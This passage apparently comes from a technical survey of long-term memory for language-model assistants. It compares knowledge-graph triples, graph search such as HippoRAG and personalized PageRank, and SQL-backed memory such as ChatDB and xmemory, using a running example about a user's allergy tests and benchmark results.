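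| 9 May | (Mara, had, second appointment); (second appointment, cost, €25); (Mara, doesn't want suggestions of, cashews) | The exception and the exact wording |

Triples work well for finding Mara's total. RET-LLM can search by relation alone, so a query for "cost" returns both payments. It would return twenty just as easily, which a chunk search limited to 15 passages can't do. But the model that writes the triples has to name the relation consistently. If it stored one payment under "cost" and the other under "price", RET-LLM would find an exact match for "cost" and not look for similar wording, so the total would be too low.

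The triples also show that Mara lives in Porto, but they contradict each other about peanuts and leave out the reason for the test and the wording of her instruction about cashews. These failures have four causes. The M+ paper questions whether triples suit complicated conversations.

Uncertainty is the easiest to fix, because the writing model can choose a more careful relation, as in (Mara, suspects an allergy to, peanuts). This only works if the model can choose relations freely, since a fixed list may have nothing suitable. MemLLM failed on a question about how endangered a species of frog is because none of its 96 relations covers conservation status.

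Conditions are harder to store, because "unless I'm cooking for others" qualifies another whole fact, and a triple has no fourth field for it. A triple can hold the exact wording if its object is the full quotation, as in (Mara, said, "never suggest cashews unless I'm cooking for others"), but then it is just a labeled chunk of raw text.

Triples can also fail to keep the details of an event together when it has several participants. If Mara took another allergy test in July and paid €30, the store would have two prices and two sets of results for "allergy test", with nothing to show which price went with which results. If the second test also cost €40, MemLLM would not record the second payment, because it stores each combination of subject, relation and object only once and would already have (allergy test, cost, €40).

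### Event nodes and qualifiers

One repair is to give each event its own node, with a name that no other event shares:

```
(test-1, type, allergy test)
(test-1, patient, Mara)
(test-1, date, 10 March)
(test-1, price, €40)
(test-1, negative for, peanuts)
(test-1, positive for, cashews)
(test-1, reason, suspicion-1)
```

A July test would be test-2, with its own date and price. The suspicion and the cashew instruction can also have nodes, so that (instruction-1, forbids suggesting, cashews) and (instruction-1, exception, cooking for others) are linked through their shared node. Modarressi, Imani and colleagues cite the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose theory of action sentences treats events in much the same way, but the RET-LLM table has no separate place for events.

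Event nodes take more work to write and to read. One sentence about the test becomes seven triples, few of which are useful alone. A reader that receives only (test-1, price, €40) can't tell who paid or for what, so the search has to return the whole group. The writing model also has to work out whether a later mention refers to the same test or a new one.

The alternative is a qualifier, an extra field attached to a triple. For example, "(Mara, doesn't want suggestions of, cashews; exception: cooking for others)" keeps the exception with the instruction. But every program that uses the store has to handle the field, because a program that skips it would treat the instruction as an absolute ban.

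*REAL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) qualifies each triple with a confidence score of up to 1, which is lower for statements containing words such as "might" or "perhaps". Ordinary searches ignore triples that score below 0.8. This would stop Mara's suspicion from affecting the answer to the question about peanuts, but it could also hide the reason for her test. The system looks at low-confidence triples only if the question asks for something uncertain, for example by including the word "maybe".

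Adding fields to a triple will not capture everything. *G-Long* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found triples effective for basic facts such as (User, like, Hiking), but notes that they can lose emotional undertones and style. The paper suggests linking the graph to the original text.

### Linking triples into a graph

To join triples into a graph, a system has to decide whether two names refer to the same thing. Mara might write "the flat in Leeds" one day and "my old place" the next. If the graph keeps these names separate, a search that starts from one won't find what she said under the other. If the system matches names too freely, it may treat her two allergy tests as one.

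Mem0's graph version embeds each new entity and reuses an existing node if their similarity is above a threshold. HippoRAG, a system for searching document collections, instead keeps both nodes and connects them with a synonym link. It extracted 107,448 distinct triples from 11,656 passages in one benchmark and added up to 191,636 synonym links.

A graph search starts from what *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) calls anchor nodes, which in graphs of facts are usually entities or concepts. To find them, a system can compare the question with entity names, whole triples or written descriptions.

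The search can then expand from the starting nodes to their neighbours. One step, or hop, from "test-1" reaches everything stored about the test, so the search retrieves the facts about that event together. The same hop also reaches Mara, and because almost every triple in her assistant's store involves her, a second hop could bring in her train journeys, recipes and colleagues.

Choi and colleagues measured this effect on LongMemEval. Their system finds the entities most similar to the question, collects the triples around them and ranks these by similarity, importance and recency. Recall at 5 was 72.2% with one hop and 60.4% with two. They attribute the drop to highly connected nodes such as "User".

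### Personalized PageRank

Instead of stopping after a fixed number of hops, a search can spread relevance through the whole graph, with less reaching the distant nodes. Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *HippoRAG*, do this with personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm Google developed for ranking web pages. The idea is to imagine someone walking through the graph at random. At each step, the walker either jumps back to a starting node, with probability α, or follows a random link from the current node. A node's relevance is the share of time that the walker spends there:

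π = αs + (1 − α)Wπ

Here π lists the relevance of every node, s gives the probability of restarting at each one, and W divides a node's relevance equally among its neighbours. HippoRAG sets α to 0.5.

Suppose that a small graph has four nodes and four two-way links: Mara–test, Mara–peanuts, Mara–Porto and test–peanuts. The question is "Why was Mara tested?", and the search starts from the test. The equation for peanuts is

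π(peanuts) = 0.5 × (π(Mara)/3 + π(test)/2)

because Mara has three links and the test has two. Solving the four equations together gives these values:

| Node | Relevance |
|---|---|
| Test | 0.579 |
| Mara | 0.207 |
| Peanuts | 0.179 |
| Porto | 0.034 |

Porto is linked to Mara but receives little relevance because it is two hops from the test and has no other connection. Peanuts receives relevance from both the test and Mara.

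HippoRAG then scores each passage of the original text by adding up the relevance of its nodes, counting repeated mentions. If each node occurs once in the sessions that mention it, the session of 10 March scores 0.966, that of 3 March 0.386, the one about the move to Porto 0.241, and that of 9 May, which contains only Mara, 0.207. The suspicion from 3 March therefore ranks second, although Mara didn't mention a test that day. The graph serves only as an index here, and the reader receives the passages.

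HippoRAG also gives common entities less starting weight. It divides each entity's weight by the number of passages it comes from, so Mara would have little weight as a starting node.

HippoRAG worked well on some questions that combine facts from several documents. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a benchmark built around entities, its recall at 5 was 89.1%, compared with 68.2% for the same embedding model without a graph. Recall rose only from 49.2% to 51.9% on MuSiQue, and it fell from 79.3% to 77.7% on HotpotQA. A single HippoRAG search was 6 to 13 times as fast as a method that alternates between searching and reasoning.

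HippoRAG is less suited to conversations because it starts from the named entities in a question, and a question like "Why was I tested?" has none. On 50 LongMemEval questions, Choi and colleagues measured a recall at 5 of 46% for HippoRAG and 92% for G-Long. When they ran personalized PageRank on G-Long's triples, recall at 5 rose to 86%, so most of the difference came from the triples rather than the graph search. Recall at 1 was still much lower with PageRank, at 17% compared with 71% for G-Long. *From RAG to Memory* (2025), which introduced HippoRAG's successor, leaves long conversations to future work.

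### Mem0's graph version and Zep

Mem0's graph version adds a knowledge graph to the extracted facts. One model call identifies entities and their types, such as person or city, and another finds relations between them. To answer a question, the system looks up the entities in the question and collects the links to and from them. It also compares the whole question with the text of every triple.

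On LoCoMo, this version scored 68.44%, compared with 66.88% for facts alone. *Mem0* also gives scores by question type, but it seems to have mixed up the labels. Its category scores average to exactly these totals if there are 841 "open-domain" questions, 282 "single-hop" and 96 "multi-hop", but *AMA* lists 841 single-hop questions, 282 multi-hop and 96 general-knowledge. The table uses the corrected labels.

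| Question type | Questions | Facts | Facts and graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 841 | 72.93% | 75.71% |
| Multi-hop | 282 | 67.13% | 65.71% |
| Time | 321 | 55.51% | 58.13% |
| General knowledge | 96 | 51.15% | 47.19% |

Under either set of labels, the graph didn't help with multi-hop questions, which are the usual reason for using one. The overall gain may not come from the graph's structure, since the reader also received about twice as much text (3,616 tokens instead of 1,764). The median time to search and answer rose from 0.71 to 1.09 seconds.

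Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, introduced a commercial memory service that also keeps the original messages in its graph. *ElephantBroker* (2026), a paper about another memory system, describes Zep's three layers:

- **Episodes** are the raw messages.
- **Entities and facts** are what a model has extracted from the episodes. The facts are links between entities, with dates that show when each was valid.
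- **Communities** are groups of closely connected entities, each with a summary.

Zep finds communities by label propagation, in which each node repeatedly takes the label most common among its neighbours until stable groups form. Mara's graph might have one community containing peanuts, cashews and the allergy test, and another containing Leeds, Porto and the flat.

According to Zep's *Context Graph overview*, the graph records which episodes each fact came from, but the reader model doesn't necessarily receive the original messages. In the analysis by Hu and colleagues, Zep searches entity summaries, triples and community summaries, and passes those same texts to the reader model.

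The extra layers take up space. *Mem0* measured more than 600,000 tokens in Zep's graph for an average LoCoMo conversation, compared with 14,000 in Mem0's own graph. It attributes the difference to Zep storing a full summary at every node as well as facts on the links. The same paper reports a LoCoMo score of 65.99% for Zep. The company Mem0 sells a competing product, so both figures need independent confirmation.

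### Graph and flat indexes compared

Comparing complete products can't show what a graph contributes, because the products differ in many other ways. Hu and colleagues compared several indexes under the same conditions. Llama 3.1 8B extracted the keys, and the search used them to find whole sessions in LongMemEval. The table gives recall at 5.

| Index | Keys | LongMemEval-S | LongMemEval-M |
|---|---|---|---|
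| Flat | A summary, facts and keywords for each session, combined in one entry | 90.5% | 70.6% |
| Similarity graph | The same entries, with links between similar ones | 84.2% | 60.4% |
| Triple graph | Entity names, linked by relations | 91.2% | 66.1% |
| Description graph | Written descriptions of entities, linked by relations | 93.3% | 76.6% |

Links between similar entries made the results worse by bringing in too many irrelevant sessions. The plain triple graph was slightly better than the flat index on the smaller set but 4.5 points worse on the larger one. Entity descriptions were the best keys on both sets.

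In one example, a user asked what they had cooked for a friend "a couple of days ago". Searching with entity names as keys found general entities such as "recipe ideas", while searching with descriptions found the entity "last weekend", whose description mentioned a chocolate cake for a friend's birthday. The extraction prompt also creates nodes for events, dates, amounts and durations as well as people and things, which already provides some of the repairs that Mara's conversation needs.

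Hu and colleagues then tested the description graph and the flat index with a reader model, which received either the five best sessions or the 20 best keys. In one set of runs, Llama 3.1 8B both extracted the keys and answered. In the other, GPT-4o mini extracted the keys, and the reader was GPT-4o according to the main results but GPT-4o mini according to an appendix.

| Benchmark and reader | Text given to the reader | Flat index | Graph index |
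|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval-S, Llama 3.1 8B | Sessions | 61.4% | 62.0% |
| LongMemEval-S, Llama 3.1 8B | Keys | 57.0% | 51.8% |
| LongMemEval-S, GPT-4o | Sessions | 76.0% | 89.2% |
| LongMemEval-S, GPT-4o | Keys | 75.2% | 69.0% |
| LongMemEval-M, Llama 3.1 8B | Sessions | 52.6% | 54.8% |
| LongMemEval-M, Llama 3.1 8B | Keys | 47.8% | 42.8% |
| LongMemEval-M, GPT-4o | Sessions | 63.8% | 75.4% |
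| LongMemEval-M, GPT-4o | Keys | 62.0% | 59.2% |

The graph index did better than the flat index whenever the reader received sessions and worse whenever it received keys. Entity descriptions are good for finding evidence but leave out much of what the reader needs. They are also much shorter than flat entries, averaging about 23 tokens compared with 271, judging by the sizes of the two stores. At those averages, 20 keys come to roughly 460 tokens from the graph and 5,400 from the flat index. A fairer test would have given the reader the same amount of text from each index.

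Besides the problem of length, entity descriptions can omit useful context. One user asked how much a painting of a sunset was worth compared with what they had paid for it. The reader received an entity description that listed a "flea market find" as worth triple its price, but did not connect the find to the painting. The flat entry also mentioned the user's interest in art history, and the reader answered correctly when given that entry.

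The best graph configuration doesn't follow any links between entities. It compares the question with the entity descriptions, finds the sessions the best matches came from, and ranks each session by its most similar entity, using the number of matching entities to break ties. When Hu and colleagues added neighbouring entities on LongMemEval-S, recall at 5 stayed at 96.4%. When they ranked sessions by the similarity of the session text instead, adding neighbours lowered recall from 95.5% to 86.2%. The experiment is therefore good evidence for an entity index whose descriptions build up over many sessions, but little evidence for graph search.

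Even that advantage depends on what the flat index searches, which in these comparisons didn't include the raw sessions. When Hu and colleagues added them as keys in the Llama runs, the flat index's recall at 5 rose to 93.8% on LongMemEval-S and 76.9% on LongMemEval-M, about the same as the graph's, and its answers became slightly more accurate. With the GPT models, the graph kept its lead, but its 13-point advantage in accuracy on LongMemEval-S is hard to explain by better retrieval alone. Adding raw sessions raised the flat index's recall from 92.8% to 95.0%, close to the graph's 96.9%, yet its accuracy stayed at about 76%.

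On HaluMem, the reader received only keys. The flat index, which could revise old entries, scored higher than the graph with Llama (58.6% to 49.4%) but lower with the GPT models (56.5% to 63.2%). Another flat index, which stored every summary, fact and keyword as a separate entry, scored higher than both with the GPT models, at 66.4%.

Extraction for LongMemEval-S took 1,181 minutes for the graph and 156 for the flat index. Search times were almost equal on that set, but on LongMemEval-M the graph took 574 milliseconds per question and the flat index 240. To save time, the team built the graph from the user's messages only and discarded those that a model judged uninformative. As a result, the graph did badly on questions about what the assistant had said.

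### Choosing which links to follow

REAL, the system with confidence scores, does follow links, but a language model helps to decide which ones. The search works in four steps:

1. A language model picks starting entities from the question and labels what the question asks about each, such as a cause or a change over time.
2. The system collects their neighbours, leaving out links that have the wrong dates, low confidence or an unsuitable label.
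3. A language model scores the resulting paths for relevance, for coherence and for how well they answer the question.
4. The system extends the best five paths by another hop, up to a maximum of three, and stops early if longer paths are no better.

If the search gets stuck, the system applies simple rules and looks for paths that fit them. One such rule is that someone who likes a thing is probably interested in it. The reader model receives the final paths with their dates and confidence scores. Lu and colleagues compared REAL with several alternatives, using DeepSeek-V3 as the reader.

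| Memory | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | 46.84% | 49.78% |
| Chunks | 58.53% | 62.20% |
| Plain triple graph | 62.64% | 66.08% |
| Mem0 | 66.67% | 71.28% |
| Mem0's graph version | 67.12% | 73.67% |
| A-Mem | 68.80% | 72.57% |
| REAL | 73.76% | 78.58% |

REAL also came first on four other benchmarks and with two other readers. Following links seems to have helped. With Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, accuracy on LongMemEval rose from 65.87% with one hop to 73.49% with three, then declined slightly with more. G-Long got worse with more than one hop, but it collected every triple within reach before ranking them, whereas REAL drops weak paths at each step. When Lu and colleagues removed REAL's components one at a time, removing path scoring hurt most, lowering average accuracy over six benchmarks from 53.43% to 51.52%.

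The size of REAL's lead over raw text is doubtful. RAW-RAG scored 89.07% on LoCoMo with GPT-4o mini, a weaker reader than DeepSeek-V3. Differences in judging may explain part of the gap between RAW-RAG and the chunk store in this comparison, but the chunk store ranked passages by cosine similarity alone, and a reranker might have improved it considerably. Lu and colleagues also chose REAL's settings from results on the same benchmarks, and DeepSeek-V3 both wrote and judged the answers.

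REAL is slower than a chunk store at almost every stage. With Qwen3-32B, it took 2.07 seconds to process each new conversation turn, against 0.25 for chunks, and 2.05 seconds to search, against 0.68. The reader then answered about 0.9 seconds faster because it had less text to read, so the user's total wait was roughly 3.8 seconds, against 3.3 with chunks.

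## Databases queried in SQL

A relational database keeps the parts of an event together in one row of a table, whereas a knowledge graph spreads them over several links that a search has to collect. The database can also add, count and compare values exactly. Programs send it instructions in a language called SQL.

Many memory systems use a database without using these abilities. *SelfMem* (2026) puts a whole transcript into one table of turns. *CALMem* (2026) stores facts in a table whose main columns are a category, a key and a value, all plain text. In such a table, Mara's test might have the key "allergy test" and the value "cost €40, negative for peanuts". The database can find that entry, but it can't add the €40 to other amounts because it has no field for them. Used this way, a database has the same strengths and weaknesses as the text it stores. It becomes a separate form of memory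 when it stores the parts of each fact in their own fields, with each amount in a number column and each date in a date column.

### Mara's conversation in two tables

A schema declares the tables, their fields and the values that each field accepts. A row is one record that fits the schema, and a query is a request that the database carries out on the rows. *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (2025) gives the example of a collection of CVs, each of which becomes one record. The schema might include a whole number for years of education and text for the email address. To find the candidates with more than two years of experience, the database compares the values in one column. The paper calls questions like this aggregative because the answer depends on many documents.

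A small schema for Mara could have two tables:

```
CREATE TABLE appointments (
    id         INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
    day        DATE NOT NULL,
    kind       TEXT NOT NULL,
    price_eur  DECIMAL(8,2)
);

CREATE TABLE test_results (
    appointment_id  INTEGER REFERENCES appointments(id),
    substance       TEXT NOT NULL,
    result          TEXT CHECK (result IN ('positive', 'negative'))
);
```

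NOT NULL means that the database refuses a row without that value, and CHECK limits a field to the listed values. After 9 May, `appointments` has two rows:

| id | day | kind | price_eur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 March | allergy test | 40.00 |
| 2 | 9 May | second appointment | 25.00 |

The rows of `test_results` refer to the appointment by its number:

| appointment_id | substance | result |
|---|---|---|
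| 1 | peanuts | negative |
| 1 | cashews | positive |

Like an event node in a graph, the appointment number would keep a second test separate from the first. Mara's total takes one line:

```
SELECT SUM(price_eur) FROM appointments;
```

The database returns 65.00. The sum would be just as exact with two thousand rows, and it would not depend on a search finding each payment. A similar query for peanuts in `test_results` returns "negative". But the tables have no column for much of what Mara said.

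| What Mara said | Why it doesn't fit | What could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| She may be allergic to peanuts | A result must be positive or negative, and she had not yet had an appointment | A table of suspicions |
| That suspicion was why she took the test | No column for reasons | A `reason` column in `appointments` |
| She moved to Porto but kept the Leeds flat until June | No table for homes | A table with cities, dates and a field for whether she lives there |
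| "never suggest cashews unless I'm cooking for others" | No table for instructions | A text column, which would again be a container |

The database also has no place for a train ticket, so the query returns her total spending only because both payments were for appointments. The database answers two of the five questions. More tables could cover the other three, but someone would have to think of adding them.

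### ChatDB and its chain of memory

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *ChatDB*, connected GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, to a MySQL database. The model writes the SQL and the database runs it:

```
if the message doesn't need the database:
    return model(message)

steps   = model("List the database steps", message)
results = []
for each step in steps:
    if the step depends on earlier results:
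        step = model("Revise the step", step, results)
    add database.run(step) to results

return model("Summarise for the user", message, steps, results)
```

The paper calls the sequence of steps a chain of memory, a name based on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its intermediate reasoning. The prompt contains worked examples of these chains.

The test case was an invented fruit shop whose records describe purchases from suppliers, sales, price changes and returns. The table shows the steps for a purchase of 24 kg of cherries and for a return.

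| Step | The shop buys cherries | A customer returns a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add the supplier, if new | Find the number of the customer's sale on that date |
| 2 | Add cherries, if new, with no price and zero stock | Look up the fruit and quantities in that sale |
| 3 | Record the purchase | Add those quantities back to the stock |
| 4 | Record what the purchase contained | Delete the items in the sale |
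| 5 | Add 24 to the stock of cherries | Delete the sale |
| 6 | Set the selling price to $1.30 | |

The model has to revise steps as it goes because some depend on the results of earlier ones. For the return, the record gives the customer's contact details and the date, but not the sale number. In the paper's example, the first query finds that number, 9, and the model inserts it into the later commands.

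The schema also stores each sale's total, calculated from that day's selling price, so later price changes don't affect past revenue. A reader of plain text would have to account for those changes every time. But the last two steps of the return delete the sale completely, so the shop could not use the database to count returned purchases unless it also kept old versions of its records.

### The fruit-shop test

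The test had 70 records, about 3,300 tokens in all, and 50 questions. Fifteen were easy, and 35 needed several steps or precise calculation. For comparison, Hu, Fu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo all the records in its prompt.

| System | Easy questions | Hard questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with all records in the prompt | 10 of 15 | 1 of 35 | 11 of 50 |
| ChatDB | 13 of 15 | 28 of 35 | 41 of 50 |

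This is a large difference, but more changed than how the records were stored. The model without a database also had to do its arithmetic in prose. For one sale of 9 kg of apples at $3.80 and 4 kg of cherries at $1.30, it set up the sum correctly but wrote $39.10 instead of $39.40. In another answer, it listed weights that add up to 137 kg but gave the total as 127. It had also missed some sales, and the correct total was 278.

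It also had little room for its calculations. Hu, Fu and colleagues kept the records short to fit within GPT-3.5 Turbo's limit of 4,096 tokens, and they considered this favourable to the model. But the limit covered both the prompt and the answer, which left fewer than 800 tokens for the calculations. The paper prints three of the model's answers, and all three break off at the limit. The model's prompt also lacked the worked examples that ChatDB had.

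The ChatDB paper states that the system could in theory handle any number of records without losing accuracy, because each database operation is free of errors. The database runs each command exactly, but the model writes the commands and can get them wrong. ChatDB got nine questions wrong even with 70 tidy records.

### Raw text with code

A fairer comparison would let the model calculate with a program in both cases. *User as Code* (2026) comes close to this with 100 questions about ten kinds of record, including trips, contacts and meals. Gemini 3 Flash, a small model from Google, counted correctly at every number of records tested when it had the raw records and a tool for running Python code. The paper's own system, which first turns the records into typed Python objects, scored at least 95%, so the extra structure gave no visible advantage. MemMachine, which retrieved 20 sentences,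 fell from 100% with 20 records to 15% with 200. Mem0 scored close to zero throughout.

These raw records were in JSON, a format with named fields, so the extraction was already done. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) has the same limitation. Its 645 counting questions are about logs from software agents and from agents in simulated environments. These logs are regular enough for a simple program to work out the correct answers. TallyMem, a system that counts by running code, scored 93.8%, and a fixed rule that counts the uses of each tool scored 89.9%.

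Counting events in conversation is much harder. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) used transcripts of a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours an episode. The correct answers came from fans' handmade records of the dice rolls and spells. The players may discuss one spell over many turns, or later agree that an event didn't happen. GPT-5 scored about 59% with one episode in its prompt. When it had a word-matching search and a tool for running code instead, its score was 16 points lower, and with two episodes it was 18 points lower. Code can count only what the search returns, and it can't determine whether two remarks refer to the same spell.

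*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) presents a better way to combine raw text with code. The text is loaded into a Python program, and GPT-5 is given only the text's length, its opening and a way to read the rest. GPT-5 then writes code that cuts the text into pieces, sends each piece to GPT-5 mini with a question and combines the replies. The method was tested on a part of Oolong in which the model has to classify each entry in a long list before counting, and on a harder version that has questions about pairs of entries.

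| Method | Oolong, 131,000 tokens | Pairs of entries, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the text in its prompt | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Code alone | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Code that can call GPT-5 mini | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Code with up to three levels of calls | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On Oolong, code alone did worse than reading the text directly, because a program can add up categories but can't classify the entries. The calls to GPT-5 mini classify them, in effect extracting records when the question arrives instead of when the user speaks. Because the model has the question during extraction, it can't discard a price for seeming unimportant, but it has to repeat the extraction for every question. With one level of calls, the average cost per question on Oolong rose from $0.14 to $0.43.

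All these results come from models released in 2025. They suggest that ChatDB's lead came more from calculation than from tables, at least when the records are already clean. A database lets a model read each message only once, but the answers then depend on how well the model read it.

### Missing and invented records

Shutova, Olenina and colleagues (2026) tested this over long histories in *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents*. In their counting tasks, several people pay for things on each other's behalf, and the question is who owes whom how much once the debts cancel out. The payments are scattered among unrelated messages. The longest tasks have at least 250 messages.

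Almost every system failed on these. Ordinary retrieval, EMem and Mem0 scored zero with Gemini 3.1 Pro, while an agent that kept its own notes in text files scored 16%. The same agent scored 7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and zero with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5. Describing how a person would organise a ledger helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash still scored zero.

The main problem was recording payments, not arithmetic. The agent handled the vast majority of messages correctly, but a settlement is wrong if even one payment is missing or invented. In one ledger, the agent recorded Bob's €18 twice, as drinks and as beers at the pub. In another, it included a €15 sandwich that nobody had mentioned. In a third case, it merged two museum payments, of €45 and €48, into one. If a model has a 99% chance of recording each of 250 payments correctly, and errors are independent,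 it records them all correctly only 8% of the time (0.99²⁵⁰). With a 99.9% chance per payment, it does so 78% of the time.

None of these systems used SQL. A database would have cancelled the debts perfectly, but it would have used the same wrong rows. Requiring every row to include a reference to its source message could prevent some errors, such as the sandwich, which had no source message. The beers are harder to deal with because two messages may describe one payment, or Bob may really have paid €18 twice, and the database has no rule for distinguishing these cases.

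### The argument for a schema

*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* makes the fullest case for using databases as memory. Its four authors work for xmemory, which sells such a system. They divide questions into six types and argue that similarity search suits only one of them.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Theme | What has Mara said about Porto? |
| Single fact | What did the allergy test cost? |
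| Total or count | How much has she spent? |
| Current state | Where does she live now? |
| Relation | What tested positive at the appointment that cost €40? |
| Absence | Has she ever been tested for hazelnuts? |

Similarity is a matter of degree, so a list ranked by it has no cutoff between correct items and merely related ones. Comparing embeddings also doesn't carry out the operations in precise questions, such as "equal to", "before" and "not". A better reranker improves the order but doesn't remove these limits. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) describes the same limit for counts that a chunk store has with Mara's payments.

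The difference is clearest when the question is whether something never happened. No single passage can prove that Mara was never tested for hazelnuts, whereas a query over `test_results` checks every row and returns nothing. But the query would also return nothing if she had taken the test and the extraction model had missed it, so an empty result only guarantees that the table has no record of the test.

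The xmemory paper largely accepts this. It says that an ordinary relational database already has the necessary properties, and that the difficulty is in filling the tables from conversation and turning questions into queries. A schema helps with filling the tables because it makes some failures visible. If `price_eur` were a required field, the database would reject a row without a price, whereas a summary without one would look normal. The model could also record that Mara didn't give a price, which is different from never having looked for one.

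### How errors in fields add up

A row is fully correct only if every field is. If a model fills m fields in order, and qᵢ is its chance of getting field i right when all earlier fields are right, then

P(row correct) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ

A payment record might have eight fields: date, amount, currency, payer, payee, purpose, method and status. If each field is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole row is right about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). With 20 fields that are each right 97% of the time, the whole row is right about 54% of the time.

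The share of fully correct rows depends heavily on whether errors in different fields are independent. With eight fields per row, it would be 95% if all the errors fell in the same few rows, perhaps because some messages are confusing, but only 60% if no row had more than one error. A wrong field also doesn't affect questions that don't use it, so Mara's total is right even if the database has the wrong payment method.

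The remedy that xmemory proposes is to extract each record in stages. For Mara's message of 10 March, it would work like this:

1. The model decides whether the message contains an appointment.
2. It decides which fields the message gives, in this case the day, the kind of appointment and the price.
3. It extracts the value of each of those fields.

After each stage, the system checks the output against the schema, including types, ranges and permitted values. It repeats only the part that failed, and the model uses the fields that passed to help with the next ones. In one version, a second model judges the output and sends back corrections.

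With up to two attempts per field, a field with accuracy q is right with probability 1 − (1 − q)². At 95%, this gives 99.75% per field and 98% for a row of eight. The calculation assumes that the checks catch every error and that the second attempt is independent of the first. A range check would reject a price of −€40, but not €45 in place of €40. Suppose that the checks catch only half of the errors and never reject a correct value. A field is then right with probability

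0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.974

and a row of eight is right about 81% of the time. This is well above 66%, but nearly one row in five would still contain an error.

### xmemory's results

The company tested extraction on insurance claims, using a schema that covered the claim, policy, insured objects and incident. Other models extracted everything in a single pass. In the table, a record is correct if all its fields are, and a claim is correct if all its records are. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

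| System | Fields (F1) | Records correct | Claims wholly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.40% | 83.56% | 42.00% |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 96.39% | 83.98% | 44.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.17% | 89.24% | 61.67% |
| xmemory | 96.97% | 86.61% | 50.00% |
| xmemory with a judge | 97.53% | 90.42% | 62.67% |

Gemini's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 is less than a point on fields but nearly 20 points on whole claims, so small differences in field accuracy can matter a great deal. The table is weaker evidence for extraction in stages. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than xmemory without its judge. With the judge, xmemory led by one point, but its results had a standard deviation of 4.9 points between runs. Even the best system made a mistake in more than a third of the claims.

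The second test covered everything from storing facts to answering questions, in four invented settings: a business, a school, a clinic and a bank. Facts changed repeatedly. For example, a system had to follow two changes of employer and the renaming of a company to say where Alice Smith works. xmemory scored 97.10% F1. The other systems scored between 80.16% (Zep) and 87.24% (Mem0 without a graph), and much of the gap came from questions about the current state.

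The test is built around a few types of entity and relation, which a schema handles well. The answer to every question fits the tables, while Mara's cashew instruction would not. The comparison omits a plain chunk store with a reranker and a model with the full history in its prompt, although these had often matched or beaten commercial memory systems elsewhere. The data is public, and competitors have been invited to run the test themselves.

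A third test involves debts, like those in Shutova and colleagues' study. Each message gives the date, place, guests, bill and payer for one lunch, and the questions include who owes whom. xmemory answered 95.2% correctly, and the other memory products between 25.7% and 73.75%. Consumer chat applications from the major AI companies reached about 92% with their own memory and tools, so xmemory's advantage over them was small. The scores are far higher than those in Shutova and colleagues' counting tasks, probably in part because a program generated each lunch from a fixed template of facts and every message contained one complete event.

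The paper also argues that a schema saves tokens when reads are frequent. It estimates, without measuring, that each write takes 10 units with a schema and 3 with text, and that each read takes 1 unit with a schema and 6 with text. With R reads per write, the totals are 10 + R for the schema and 3 + 6R for text. At ten reads per write, the schema uses 20 units and text uses 63. The schema uses fewer units whenever there are more than 1.4 reads per write. A shop may look up its stock many times a day, but if most of what people tell an assistant is never needed again, as Tan and colleagues suggest, the assistant's average could be well below 1.4 reads per write.

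### Turning questions into SQL

Correct rows still give a wrong answer if the query is wrong. Suppose that the model connects Mara's two tables before adding up her payments:

```
SELECT SUM(price_eur)
FROM appointments
JOIN test_results ON appointment_id = id;
```

This query returns 80.00. Joining the tables produces one row for each test result, so the €40 is counted twice, once for peanuts and once for cashews. The join omits the second appointment because it has no test results. The query is valid SQL, and €80 looks plausible.

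In *MTSQL-R1*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in conversations, where a question may depend on earlier ones. They sorted the errors into five kinds.

| Kind of error | Example with Mara's tables |
|---|---|
| The database can't run the query | It asks for a column called `cost`, which doesn't exist |
| Wrong table or column | It looks for peanuts in `kind` instead of `substance` |
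| Wrong connection between tables | The join that returns €80 |
| Forgotten condition | Mara asks about March, then "how many appointments was that?", and the query counts all months |
| Wrong calculation | It averages the prices instead of adding them |

On two benchmarks of this kind, CoSQL and SParC, queries from GPT-4.1 returned the right result 61% and 62% of the time. Guo and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, to run each query, check the result, compare the query with earlier turns of the conversation and correct it if necessary. Their model reached 80% and 79%. On CoSQL, its accuracy fell from 79.9% to 74.6% when they removed its ability to run queries, and to 77.8% without the comparison with earlier turns.

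Running a query exposes errors that produce a failure message or an empty result. It is less useful for catching a wrong number that looks plausible, and calculation errors hardly declined with training. The benchmark scores also depend on the SQL for earlier turns being correct. When the model had to build on its own earlier queries, it scored 76.5% on CoSQL.

Stronger models have appeared since GPT-4.1, and a memory database can be much simpler than the ones in these tests. The xmemory paper cites Spider 2.0, a 2024 benchmark of business databases with thousands of columns, on which the best agents solved only about 21% of the tasks. The xmemory paper recommends designing the schema for the model that will query it, with few tables, plain names and fields that match the expected questions. In Mara's case, a saved query for total spending would avoid the faulty join, but saved queries only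 help with questions that someone anticipated.

### When the schema has to change

Suppose that Mara's assistant gets its first question about why she took the test. A developer can add a column:

```
ALTER TABLE appointments ADD COLUMN reason TEXT;
```

Both existing rows now have an empty `reason`. To fill in the first, a model has to reread what Mara said on 3 March. If the application kept only the rows, the reason is lost, because a record can't contain more information about the answer than the text it came from (the data processing inequality).

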